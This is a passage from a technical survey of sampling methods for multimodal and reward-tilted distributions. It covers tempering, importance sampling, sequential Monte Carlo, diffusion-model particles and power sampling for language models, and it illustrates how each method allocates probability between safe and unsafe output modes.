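where μ is the peak of the mode that x belongs to. The second factor restores each peak to its original height, and heating widens every mode by the same factor, so the shares don't change. In the 20-dimensional example at T = 2, it multiplies the safe mode by 1,024 relative to the unsafe one, which exactly cancels the loss. On the ten-dimensional target that had trapped ordinary tempering, a sampler using weight-preserving levels moved between both modes.

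A five-dimensional experiment compared ordinary parallel tempering with a practical weight-preserving version, on four skewed modes that each held 25% of the probability. In ten runs, ordinary parallel tempering estimated one mode's share at anywhere from 10% to 51%. The weight-preserving version estimated it at 22–28% and took about twice as long.

The method needs the location, height and curvature of every mode, and works best when the modes are nearly Gaussian. *Modular Markov chain Monte Carlo with application to multimodal sampling* (2026) warns that moves can have low acceptance rates when the modes are far from elliptical, especially in high dimensions. A diffusion model usually doesn't provide the density needed to compare the modes.

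Bhatnagar and Randall's remedy, entropy dampening, corrects for the number of states instead. In the Potts model, they divide each colouring's tempered probability by N^(1 − β), where N is the number of colourings with the same colour counts and β runs from 0 at the hottest level to 1 at the target. The total probability of each group of colourings is then its target probability raised to the power β, up to normalisation. The clusters flatten together and stay in the same places, so the ordered ones no longer vanish at high temperature. Bhatnagar and Randall prove that, with these levels, simulated tempering takes polynomial time on the three-state Potts model, as does parallel tempering on the Ising model, with or without an external field that favours one colour.

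Entropy dampening requires an exact count of the states in each group. A simple formula gives this count for the Potts model, but Bhatnagar and Randall acknowledge that one can solve that model without a Markov chain. To use the method on a generative model, a developer would have to know the volume of each kind of output.

### Starting with a sample in every mode

A developer who already has samples from the target may not need a chain that crosses between modes. Lee and Santana-Gijzen describe data-based initialisation, which picks one of these samples at random and runs an ordinary chain from it. The chain only has to mix within a mode, because the samples already fall into the modes in roughly the right proportions. For m modes and a total variation error of ε, the method needs on the order of m/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two modes and an error of 0.05, that is about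 800 samples.

For a reward-tilted target, the developer usually has samples from the base model instead. In the earlier example with q = 0.1 and λΔ = 5, starting from these samples would leave about 90% of the runs in the unsafe mode, although the target puts 5.7% of its mass there.

Lee and Santana-Gijzen's own method, Re-ALPS, needs only one starting point x_k in each mode. Its levels have the form

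π(x) · Σ_k w_k q_β(x − x_k),

where each q_β is a bump centred on a starting point. At the coldest level, the bumps are narrow spikes of nearly the same shape, so the sampler can jump directly from one to another. At the other end of the ladder they are flat, and the distribution is the target. At each level, the method estimates the weights w_k by simulation so that no mode's share collapses. The version it builds on, in *Annealed Leap-Point Sampler for Multimodal Target Distributions* (2021), relies on the modes looking Gaussian at cold temperatures, and Re-ALPS removes that requirement.

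Re-ALPS provably takes polynomial time if the sampler mixes quickly within each mode and each mode supplies at least a fixed fraction of the probability around its own starting point. That fraction can't exceed the smallest mode's share of the target, so the guarantee weakens when the unsafe mode is rare. Re-ALPS also doesn't search for modes, so it may never visit an unsafe mode if nobody supplies a starting point there. It needs the target density up to a constant, which limits its use with diffusion models.

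### Why other theorems find that tempering is fast

These failures don't contradict Son's proof of a polynomial bound for tempering. The proof keeps the dimension and the energy fixed as the temperature falls, whereas in the negative results the problem itself grows.

| Result | What grows | Each mode's share on the ladder | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son, two wells | 1/T | At least a fixed amount, by assumption | Polynomial |
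| Woodard and colleagues, equal-width Gaussians | Dimension | At least half its share of the target | Polynomial |
| Woodard and colleagues, unequal-width Gaussians | Dimension | Exponentially small for the narrow mode | Exponential |
| Bhatnagar and Randall, three-state Potts | Number of sites | Exponentially small for the ordered clusters | Exponential |

The constant in Son's bound depends implicitly on dimension. Consider two equally deep wells in 20 dimensions, one half as wide as the other. At low temperatures the narrow well holds about a millionth of the probability, and this share hardly changes as the temperature falls further. Son's assumption therefore holds, but the constant includes the factor exp(−C/s), where s is the smaller share, and here that factor is about exp(−1,000,000·C). Another factor in the constant is at most exp(−2R/T₀), where R is the difference between the highest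 and lowest energy and T₀ is the top temperature. With R = 50 and T₀ = 1, that factor is below 10⁻⁴³. If R grows in proportion to the dimension while T₀ stays the same, the guarantee weakens exponentially with dimension.

The equal-width result shows that increasing the dimension does not make tempering fail if every mode keeps its share of the probability as the temperature changes. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) extends this kind of result with mixing-time bounds that are polynomial in the dimension, the distance between modes and log(1/ε). Any such theorem about ordinary tempering needs an assumption that excludes the unequal-width mixtures.

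All these results concern mathematical distributions and none measures harm, so applying them to a safety problem is an inference. A deployed model has a fixed dimension and a fixed target temperature, and the quantity to estimate is the smallest share of probability that the safe mode has at any level of the temperature ladder. For a robot arm's next movement with seven coordinates, a safe mode half as wide as the unsafe one still has 1/11 of the unsafe mode's probability at T = 2, and never less than 1/128 at any temperature. Tempering also suits a choice between two routes that leave equal room for variation, since neither route loses its share as the temperature rises.

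Tempering is more likely to fail on long plans and images. A safe output may have to meet many requirements at once, with any single violation making it unsafe, which would make the safe mode narrow in many directions. A plan of 50 waypoints on a flat floor has 100 coordinates. If the safe route allowed half as much independent variation in each coordinate as the unsafe one, its share at T = 2 would be 1 in 10¹⁵, as in the first table. Tempering only the reward avoids the effect of width, but still works poorly when q is very small.

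The unsafe mode might also be the narrow one. A tempering run that starts in a broad safe mode could then produce only safe samples, even if the unsafe mode holds half of the target's probability.

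## Many particles and repeated draws

A policy that starts each output from fresh noise has a simple way out of an unsafe mode, which is to draw again. If the base model produces a safe output with probability q, then at least one of n independent draws is safe with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Reaching 99% takes 44 draws at q = 0.1, as before, and about 4,600 at q = 0.001. The draws have to start from different points, because a thousand Langevin runs that all begin in the unsafe mode will mostly end there. The developer must also decide which draw to use.

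### Keeping the highest reward

Best-of-n keeps the draw with the highest reward. In the two-mode example with q = 0.1 and a correct reward, the result is unsafe only when every draw is unsafe, so the unsafe mass is 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.8% for 27 draws, close to the tilted target's 5.7% at λΔ = 5, and 1% for 44 draws. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so λ and the size of the gap make no difference, as in the mode-selection simulation.

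Taking the best of n draws makes a mistaken reward more harmful. If the reward is higher in the unsafe mode, the result is safe only when all n draws are safe, which has probability qⁿ. At λΔ = −1, the tilt raises the unsafe mass from 90% to 96%. The best of two draws is unsafe with probability 99%, and the best of 44 is practically always unsafe.

When scoring errors are rare, best-of-n can be the safer method. An output can be selected only if it is among the draws, so best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. In the earlier example, one in a million unsafe outputs mistakenly scores 3, while safe outputs score 1. At λ = 6.8, the exact tilt is 88% unsafe. The best of 44 draws is about 1% unsafe, because a mis-scored output appears in only 0.004% of batches. With a million draws per batch, one would appear in 59% of batches.

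*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that keeps the K best of N starting points for an image generator. The paper describes this as a crude approximation to sampling from the tilted distribution, but it improved the results.

### Importance weights

Importance sampling targets the tilted distribution π itself. Each output x drawn from p gets the weight exp(λ r(x)), which is proportional to π(x)/p(x). The developer then picks one of the n outputs with probability proportional to its weight. This requires only the reward's value, so it also works with a pass/fail check.

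At λΔ = 5, a safe output has 148 times the weight of an unsafe one. With ten draws, the chosen output is unsafe 38% of the time, mostly because 35% of batches contain no safe output. This rate falls to 8.1% with 44 draws and 6.3% with 100, and approaches 5.7% as n grows.

Rejection sampling gives exactly 5.7%. It accepts each draw with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and keeps drawing until it accepts one. Here that takes 9.4 draws on average. But the developer must know r_max, and a single extreme score makes the method very slow. With the one-in-a-million output that scores 3, it would need about 175,000 draws at λ = 5.

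Unequal weights also reduce the information in a batch. The effective sample size is 1/Σw̄ᵢ², where the w̄ᵢ are the weights scaled to sum to one. In the two-mode example, 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 112. The effective sample size does not show whether the draws have missed a mode. If all the draws are unsafe, their weights are equal and the effective sample size is n, its maximum.

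### How many draws the weights need

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate needs roughly exp(KL(π‖p)) draws. More precisely, if log(π/p) typically fluctuates by s under π, then exp(KL + O(s)) draws are enough and exp(KL − O(s)) are too few.

With too few draws, the weighted estimate can put nearly all the probability on outputs with low π/p. If those outputs are the unsafe ones, the estimated unsafe mass is close to 100% even when the true mass is small.

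The older approach uses the variance of the estimate to set the number of draws, which can give a number far larger than necessary. Suppose the base model is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Formulas from Chatterjee and Diaconis give about 3,700 draws by the KL rule and 2.8 million by the variance rule. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes cases in which the mean squared error is infinite but the KL rule still gives a finite number of draws.

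The rule gives only an order of magnitude. In the two-mode example the KL divergence is 1.96, so the rule suggests seven draws, yet 48% of batches of seven contain no safe output. The theorem's explicit bound overestimates the number needed, requiring about 71,000 draws for an average error of 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they didn't try to make their bounds tight.

The threshold is different for estimating the probability of a rare event A to within a small percentage of its value. It is exp(KL(π_A‖p)) draws, where π_A is the target restricted to A. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the full theorem also depends on how widely the log weights vary. For the mis-scored output above, the threshold is about 1.1 million draws, regardless of how much probability the tilt gives that output.

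### Why a rare safe mode makes the divergence large

Oh and colleagues prove that a rare high-reward region forces the KL divergence to be large. Let the region have base probability q, and let every output in it score at least Δ more than every output outside it. The tilt then gives the outside at most ((1 − q)/q)·exp(−λΔ) times the region's probability. If

λΔ ≥ log(1/q) + log((1 − η)/η),

the region holds at least 1 − η of the target. Now sort all outputs into two groups, inside and outside the region. Grouping outputs never increases a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two-group distributions is a lower bound on the full one:

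KL(π‖p) ≥ (1 − η) log(1/q) − h(η),

with h(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), which is never more than 0.7. The divergence is therefore at least of order log(1/q), and its exponential is close to 1/q. For a target with 99% of its probability in the region, the bound gives about 880 draws at q = 0.001 and 820,000 at q = one in a million. This agrees with the simple count of how long one waits for the first safe draw.

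The divergence can be much larger than log(1/q), because it also includes changes of shape within a mode. For example, if the variance of a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions is reduced from 1 to 0.1, no draw has to change mode, but the KL divergence is 70, which calls for about 3 × 10³⁰ draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) names two remedies, drawing more samples or using tempering to reduce the divergence.

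### Annealed importance sampling

Annealed importance sampling splits one large change of distribution into many small ones. Each run works as follows.

1. Start at a high temperature T₁, or from the base model with λ = 0, and set the weight to 1.
2. Take Langevin steps towards the distribution at the current level.
3. Multiply the weight by the ratio of the next level's unnormalised density to the current one's, evaluated at the current point X. For density temperatures this factor is exp(−U(X)(1/Tₖ₊₁ − 1/Tₖ)). For a reward whose strength rises from λₖ to λₖ₊₁, it is exp((λₖ₊₁ − λₖ) r(X)).
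4. Go to the next level and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the target.

The developer makes N independent runs and keeps each run's final point and weight. Neal's *Annealed Importance Sampling* shows why this is valid by treating the whole path of a run as one draw from a larger space, where the product of the factors is an ordinary importance weight. The steps at each level must leave that level's distribution invariant, but they don't have to mix, because poor mixing makes the weights more uneven but still correct.

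For the narrowing Gaussian, the gain is very large. *Convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions* (Agarwal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that about d/v levels keep the variance of the weights bounded, where d is the dimension and v is the final variance, assuming perfect mixing at each level. For d = 100 and v = 0.1, that is 1,000 levels.

Extra annealing levels don't help when a run can never change mode and the reward is constant on each mode. In the two-mode example, raising λΔ from 0 to 5 in five equal steps multiplies a safe run's weight by e at each step, so the final weight is e⁵, about 148, the same as in plain importance sampling. Annealing helps with a rare mode only if runs can reach it at an early level.

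### Resampling

Sequential Monte Carlo carries all N runs, now called particles, through the levels together. After computing the weights at each level, it draws N new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. High-weight particles get several copies, and low-weight ones tend to disappear. It then resets all weights to 1, and the next round of Langevin steps moves the copies apart.

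This shifts probability between modes without any particle crossing a barrier. If we start with 1,000 draws from the base model, about 100 of them safe, and raise λΔ in five steps of 1, the expected number of safe particles goes from 100 to 232, 451, 691, 858 and 943, ignoring random fluctuations. These 943 all descend from the original 100 safe draws, and their share of the particles matches the target's 94.3%.

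Resampling can't create a safe particle if none of the original particles is safe, and it can lose one by chance. With one safe particle among ten, the first resampling step drops it 7% of the time. Han, Iyer and Slepčev (2025), in *Polynomial complexity sampling from multimodal distributions using sequential Monte Carlo*, mention the common precaution of resampling only when a measure of weight quality, such as the effective sample size, falls below a threshold.

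The table compares the methods on the two-mode example. In the last column, λΔ is 9.7, which brings the target's unsafe mass back to 5.7%. The annealed runs start from the base model and never change mode.

| Method | Unsafe, correct reward, q = 0.1 | Unsafe, mistaken reward, q = 0.1 | Unsafe, correct reward, q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 5.7% | 96% | 5.7% |
| One draw from the base model | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
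| Best of 44 | 1.0% | almost 100% | 96% |
| Weighted choice among 44 draws | 8.1% | 96% | 96% |
| Weighted choice among 44 annealed runs | 8.1% | 96% | 96% |
| Rejection sampling | 5.7%, 9.4 draws | 96%, 1.1 draws | 5.7%, 940 draws |

Sequential Monte Carlo with 44 particles does slightly worse than 8.1% in the first column, because each resampling step adds noise. It does better when the reward varies within a mode or when the particles can move between modes at the early levels. When q is 0.001, every method that stops at 44 draws fails about equally.

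### Convergence at low temperature

Agarwal and colleagues prove how much Langevin time annealed importance sampling needs when hot particles can cross between wells. Their energy is a smooth function on a torus (a periodic box), with two wells of nearly equal depth but possibly different shapes. The inverse temperatures are evenly spaced. As the final temperature T falls, the number of levels and the Langevin time per level both grow like 1/T, while the number of runs depends only on the permitted error δ. The total Langevin time therefore grows like 1/(T²δ²), up to a factor logarithmic in δ.

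With a barrier 20 times the temperature, the growth factor is 400, compared with 485 million for plain Langevin sampling, before constants.

The proof bounds the variance of the final weights by a product with one factor per level. Each factor is the largest expected square of that level's weight ratio over all starting points. Once a run has settled in its well, this factor depends mainly on how much the well's share of the probability changes between two levels. If the shares barely change, the product stays bounded even though cold runs never cross between wells.

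*Rapid convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions on Rd* (Son, 2026) removes the periodic box and allows any finite number of wells. On unbounded space a run can move far away, so the energy must grow at least quadratically at large distances. The computation required is still of order 1/(T²δ²) up to logarithms, and it rises linearly with the energy of the starting points. The theorem also covers mixtures of Gaussians with different shapes, provided the wells hold comparable probability, the critical points are not flat and the first temperature is low enough.

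For sequential Monte Carlo, Han and colleagues study the same kind of energy on a periodic box. They split the particles' distribution into the target, an imbalance between the wells, and a remainder that decays quickly. At low temperature, Langevin steps take exponentially long to correct the imbalance, but it is small after the hot level, and resampling keeps it small from one level to the next. *Convergence of a Sequential Monte Carlo algorithm towards multimodal distributions on Rd* (Han, 2025) extends the result to unbounded space for energies whose Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives, is bounded, and limits the error with high probability instead of on average.

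| Method | Space | Growth of the proven time bound as T falls |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling | Either | Exponential in 1/T |
| Annealed importance sampling | Periodic box | 1/T² |
| Annealed importance sampling | Unbounded | 1/T² |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Periodic box | Slightly faster than 1/T⁴ |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Unbounded | 1/T⁷, up to logarithms |
| Parallel tempering (Son's earlier result) | Periodic box | 1/T¹¹ |

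These are upper bounds, so the table doesn't rank the methods by how well they work in practice. Independent runs are easier to analyse than particles that resampling has made dependent. When Agarwal and colleagues rescale the weights across all runs at every level, their bound worsens to about 1/T⁴, but they say the two versions perform comparably and suspect that the worse bound comes from the proof.

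### What the constants hide

All these theorems fix the energy and the dimension and let only the temperature fall. Han and colleagues calculate the constants for an idealised sampler that mixes at once within each mode and rarely changes mode when cold. With J modes and M levels, it needs C·M²/δ² particles, where

C = J²(2 exp(2RV) + 1)²(1 + R)².

R is the largest ratio between the normalised densities of neighbouring levels. It is at least 1, and is close to 1 on a fine ladder. V is the total change in the logarithm of each mode's share along the ladder, summed over the modes.

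If two modes keep the same shares throughout, V is 0 and C is about 144. In the two-mode example, the safe share rises from 10% to 94.3%, so V is 5 and C is at least 31 billion. This value of C is far too pessimistic, since a weighted choice among 100 draws comes within one percentage point of the target.

When modes differ in width, the exponential in C does reflect a real difficulty, which particle methods share with tempering. Suppose two modes are equally likely, the safe one is half as wide as the unsafe one, and the ladder starts at density temperature 2. Then V is (d/2) log 2, and exp(2V) is 2^d, or about a million in 20 dimensions and 10³⁰ in 100. By the earlier figures, one particle in 1,025 is safe at the top of the ladder in 20 dimensions, so 10,000 particles could work. In 100 dimensions, only one in 10¹⁵ is safe.

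Han and colleagues identify a case in which the constants don't grow with dimension. The separate wells must involve only a fixed number of coordinates, the energy must be the sum of a term for those wells and a single convex well in the other coordinates, and the number of levels must grow like d/T. None of the papers gives the dependence on dimension for the full Langevin theorems. The lower bound that Lee and Santana-Gijzen cite suggests that the constants grow exponentially with dimension for unequal-width mixtures.

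Like Son's tempering theorem, these results require every well to hold at least a fixed share of the probability at every temperature. A developer doesn't want the unsafe well to meet this requirement. Han and colleagues exclude targets in which one well's share becomes exponentially small, because sampling that well becomes a rare-event problem. Particle methods may still perform well on such targets, but these theorems don't guarantee it. The theorems also assume exact Langevin motion and leave out the error from finite steps.

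In Han and colleagues' test in 20 dimensions, an intermediate number of levels gave good estimates. The target had 80% of its probability in a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.2 and 20% in one of standard deviation 0.25. Each run used 10,000 particles and 5,000 Langevin steps, divided equally among the levels. When there were too few levels, the jumps between them were too large for the weights to correct, while too many levels left the particles no time to spread out within their wells, and most of the weight ended up on a few points.

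### Particles inside a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, the denoising steps can serve as the levels. Yoon and colleagues describe the usual weight update for a particle that moves from one noisy state to the next:

new weight = old weight × exp(λ(r_new − r_old)) × p(step)/g(step).

Here r_new and r_old are the rewards of the network's best guesses at the finished output, p(step) is the pretrained model's probability density for that step, and g(step) is the density under guidance. The last factor corrects for the guidance. If the starting weight is exp(λr) for the first guess, the reward terms cancel from step to step and leave the exponential of the finished output's reward. Bad early guesses therefore don't bias the result if there are enough particles.

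With few particles, resampling on a poor early guess can delete particles that would have become safe. Yoon and colleagues add that guidance weakens near the end of the pass because it is proportional to the size of the added noise, which shrinks to zero.

They therefore use part of the budget to find better starting noise. Their chain shrinks the current noise slightly, adds fresh Gaussian noise and a reward-gradient term, and then accepts or rejects the result. The proposals still resemble ordinary starting noise, so the acceptance rate does not collapse in the 65,536 dimensions of FLUX, where an ordinary Langevin chain with an accept/reject test would reject almost every move. Their chain is the untempered one in Oh and colleagues' comparison.

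In that comparison, the particle methods that started from ordinary noise used 40 particles. If one in 1,000 starting points leads to the high-reward region, 40 particles have a 3.9% chance of including at least one such point. The rewards in both papers measure layout, object counts or visual appeal, so it remains unknown how rare good starting points would be for a harm-related reward.

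## Sampling whole responses from language models

Most language models write a response one token at a time and never revise it, so the first few words can commit the model to a refusal or to a harmful answer. Drawing a new response from the start is the simplest remedy. Other methods rewrite part of a finished response, or generate several responses in parallel and drop some along the way. Unlike diffusion models, language models give the exact probability of any response, which makes an accept/reject test easy to compute.

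### Tempering tokens and tempering responses

A language model gives a response x of L tokens the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}).

The usual way to make a model stick to its likelier outputs is to lower the token temperature. At each step, the program raises every next-token probability to a power α > 1 and rescales the results to sum to one. The power distribution instead raises the probability of the whole response to that power and rescales only once:

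π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_y p(y)^α.

The power distribution is the base model at density temperature T = 1/α, and it differs from token tempering. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a two-token example, rescaled here so that its probabilities sum to one. One response begins with the token a and has probability 4/9. Two others begin with b and have probability 5/18 each. With α = 2, token tempering squares the total probability of each first token and compares (4/9)² with (5/9)², so the chance of starting with a falls from 44% to 39%. The power distribution squares the probability of each response and compares (4/9)² with 2 × (5/18)², which raises the chance of a from 44% to 56%.

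If *a* begins the only wording of a refusal and *b* begins two wordings of a harmful answer, one kind of sharpening raises the probability of a harmful answer and the other lowers it. The number of wordings has the same effect as the width of a mode under density temperature. This effect can also make unsafe responses more likely. For example, if 1,000 equally likely safe responses share 99% of the base probability and a single stock unsafe response has the other 1%, the unsafe response has 91% of the power distribution at α = 4.

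Since p(x)^α = p(x) exp((α − 1) log p(x)), the power distribution is a reward-tilted distribution with reward log p(x) and tilt strength α − 1. It needs no reward model, but any information it contains about harm comes from the base model's probabilities. If each mode in the earlier example with q = 0.1 were a single response, setting α = 4 would raise the unsafe mass from 90% to 99.98%.

### Rewriting a response from a random point

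Nobody can sum p(y)^α over all possible responses, so Karan and Du use a Metropolis–Hastings chain, in which that sum cancels. It builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Add a block to the current text, using the base model at token temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, keep everything before it and rewrite the rest.
3. Accept or reject the new text with the same Metropolis test as for Langevin steps, taking p(x)^α as the target density.
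4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1.

Each stage targets the power distribution over texts of the current length and starts from the previous stage's result. This avoids starting a long chain from a very poor response.

Karan and Du tested the method at α = 4 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The open model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with token tempering and 74.8% with the chain. Token tempering alone achieved about three quarters of the chain's gain over ordinary sampling. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, the model solved 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the chain scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-learned model 53.7%. For a typical MATH500 answer, the chain generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

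Accuracy levelled off at about ten rewrites per block, which doesn't show that the chain had reached its target distribution. Karan and Du warn that such chains can need exponentially many steps to mix, and that long responses make the problem worse.

Mixing is slow partly because a random cut rarely falls early in the text. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a response usually contains a few important decisions, such as which proof technique to use, followed by many tokens that carry them out. Suppose the first ten tokens decide whether a model refuses. With five blocks of 192 tokens and ten rewrites per block, an average of only 1.2 cuts would fall in those ten tokens, and about 30% of runs would have no cuts there.

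Zhou and colleagues cut the response where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen. They tested this rule by rewriting MATH500 responses 16 times from each of several positions. The number of distinct final answers averaged 63% of the number of rewrites when rewriting began after a large rise in uncertainty, and 47% when it began after a small one. With these cuts, the chain's MATH500 score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 73.1% to 79.0% in their setup.

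They also prove that the number of steps to mix grows with the number of decisions in a response, whereas with uniform cuts it is at least of order L/b, where b is the position of the first decision. The proof assumes that all complete responses have nearly equal probability under the target, so a chain has no energy barriers to cross. The theorem therefore covers the difficulty of finding the right place to cut, but a chain may still reject most of the changes of strategy it proposes.

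Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, study barriers in text. Their chain hides one random token at a time and redraws it with a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. They prove that if every single-token change leading out of a region of text lowers the model's score by at least Δ, the chance of leaving in one step is at most V·exp(−Δ/T), where V is the vocabulary size and T is the temperature. With V = 30,000 and Δ = 20, this bound is about one in 16,000 at T = 1 and one in eight trillion at T = 0.5.

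In their experiments, chains on the model BERT stayed in one cluster of related texts for hundreds or thousands of steps. They also ran pairs of chains on a similar model, RoBERTa, from different starting texts but with shared randomness. Below a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2, the two chains typically failed to meet within 10,000 steps. Masked models' predictions for different positions also aren't consistent with any single distribution over texts, so one can't calculate the long-run unsafe mass of such a chain from the individual predictions.

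The same rewriting scheme works with an ordinary reward. QAlign, which Faria and Smith (2025) introduce in *Sample, Don't Search*, draws each rewrite from the untempered base model. The base probabilities then cancel, and the chain accepts a new response with probability

min(1, exp(λ(r(x′) − r(x))) · L/L′),

where L and L′ are the lengths of the old and new responses. The method needs only the ability to continue a given text, so it can also run on a closed model through an interface that allows this.

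Rewriting a response from a random position can still be slower than sampling a new one from scratch. Suppose the first ten of 1,000 tokens decide whether a response is safe, and a rewrite from any of those ten gives a safe response with probability 0.1. A chain at an unsafe response then needs about 1,000 rewrites on average to reach a safe one, while independent sampling needs ten draws. Faria and Smith acknowledge that keeping the start of the old response limits how fast the chain can explore.

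Tests of QAlign covered mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Average accuracy was 57% higher, in relative terms, than with a single response. With enough computation, best-of-n got worse because it increasingly selected responses the reward model overrated. QAlign, whose target stays fixed, did not get worse. However, QAlign returns the most common answer in the chain, or the response most similar to the others, so its output isn't a single draw from the tilted distribution.

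### Growing many responses at once

Rewrites are slow because they have to happen one after another. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution by extending 64 responses in parallel. After each token, the method multiplies the response's weight by p(token)^α / g(token), where g is the distribution that proposed the token. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that don't look ahead, sampling tokens at temperature 1/α gives the steadiest weights. The factor is then Σ_v p(v)^α, summed over all possible next tokens v, so it doesn't depend on which token was drawn.

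The factor still depends on the text so far. At α = 4, it is 0.66 if the model gives two options 90% and 10%, and 0.125 if it gives them 50% each. If two responses differ this way at ten tokens, one ends up with 16 million times the weight of the other, only because the model was more certain while writing it. To make this gap grow more slowly, Azizi and colleagues raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, which leaves the final target unchanged.

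On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Power-SMC scored 76.1%, compared with 74.8% for Metropolis–Hastings and 71.4% for the most likely of 64 independent responses. It took 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis–Hastings took 18 times as long. After a resampling step, the 64 responses descended from only about 14 distinct ones on average.

### Evidence that the samplers don't converge

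Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested whether these methods reach the power distribution by running Metropolis–Hastings chains for 400 steps. As α grew, the chains increasingly behaved like a greedy search, staying at one high-probability text and accepting few rewrites except more probable ones.

For Power-SMC at α = 4, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the 64 final responses had only six distinct beginnings. On the MATH500 problem examined, the probabilities of the final responses hardly changed with α, although the target distribution changes a great deal.

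Talwar and colleagues then replaced the weights with a simple selection rule. Their method generates 16 responses at low token temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. The table gives MATH500 accuracy, where "trained to match" is a model they fine-tuned to produce the power distribution.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
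| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Token tempering | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N, highest average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with repeated selection | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Trained to match | Collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Repeated selection came within one point of Power-SMC on all three models. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower, but plain best-of-N scored slightly higher than Power-SMC. Most of the gains therefore seem to come from selecting probable text, which doesn't require convergence to any distribution.

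The comparison by Zhou and colleagues limits this conclusion. They gave best-of-N at least as many tokens as their improved chain, but the chain still scored higher in all six settings when best-of-N used ordinary draws, and in five of six when it used low-temperature draws. However, they didn't test the repeated-selection variant, and scoring higher than best-of-N doesn't prove that the chain converged.

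The fine-tuned model avoids the sampling problem because it generates responses normally after training. Its training uses log p(x) as the reward, with the usual KL penalty. Talwar and colleagues trained in stages, raising α from 1.5 to 4. The fine-tuned model performed best with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including 41.0% on GPQA against 35.8% for Power-SMC, but it scored below Power-SMC on MATH500 with Phi-3.5-mini.

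On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed to very short answers. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, and the power distribution magnifies the difference. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response is 13,000 times as probable as a 100-token one, and α = 4 raises that ratio to 3 × 10¹⁶. The samplers had avoided such answers because they never got close to the target distribution, so with this reward, a sampler that gets closer to it can give worse responses.

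### Backtracking with an imperfect value function

A sampler could choose each token correctly the first time if it knew how good the possible endings were. Define the value of a partial response y as

V(y) = E[exp(λ r(x)) | x begins with y],

where the base model writes the rest. This is the text version of the h-function in exact guidance. Choosing each next token with probability proportional to p(token | y) · V(y followed by token) gives an exact draw from the reward-tilted distribution.

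In practice, developers train a network to estimate V, and small errors add up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes random strings of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the reward forbids *c*. A correct sampler picks *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance from the target is then about 19% for strings of 100 letters and 55% for strings of 1,000. If 1,000-letter strings with more than 512 *a*'s were unsafe, the probability of an unsafe string would rise from 21% to 76%.

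Their remedy, VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens. It treats partial responses as points on a branching tree and walks along the branches. From a partial response y, the walk

- adds a token with weight p(token | y) · V̂(y followed by token), where V̂ is the estimated value;
- deletes the last token with weight V̂(y);
- stays in place half of the time, which the proof requires.

This corrects errors because the walk makes each step and its reverse equally often in the long run. If the weights for leaving each text y are multiplied by p(y), the probability that the base model writes y, then the step from y to a longer text y′ and the step back both have weight p(y′)V̂(y′). The walk therefore visits a complete response x, which has only one neighbour, in proportion to p(x)V̂(x). If the program uses the true reward for complete responses, this equals p(x) exp(λr(x)), however wrong the estimates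 for partial responses are.

The walk can also move between modes. With exact values, the total weight of the partial responses is Z at every length, so the walk moves fairly freely between short and long texts. It can back up to the point where safe and unsafe responses diverge and resample from there, much as tempering lets a state move to a higher temperature and back.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of V, the walk needs on the order of L²(1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ) steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. After that many steps, the distribution of its complete responses is within δ of the target in total variation. If the walk stops at an unfinished response, it has to run again, which brings the total to about L³ steps. They note that a simple change reduces the total to about L². For 1,000 tokens, that is still about a million steps, although each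 step can add a block of text instead of one token.

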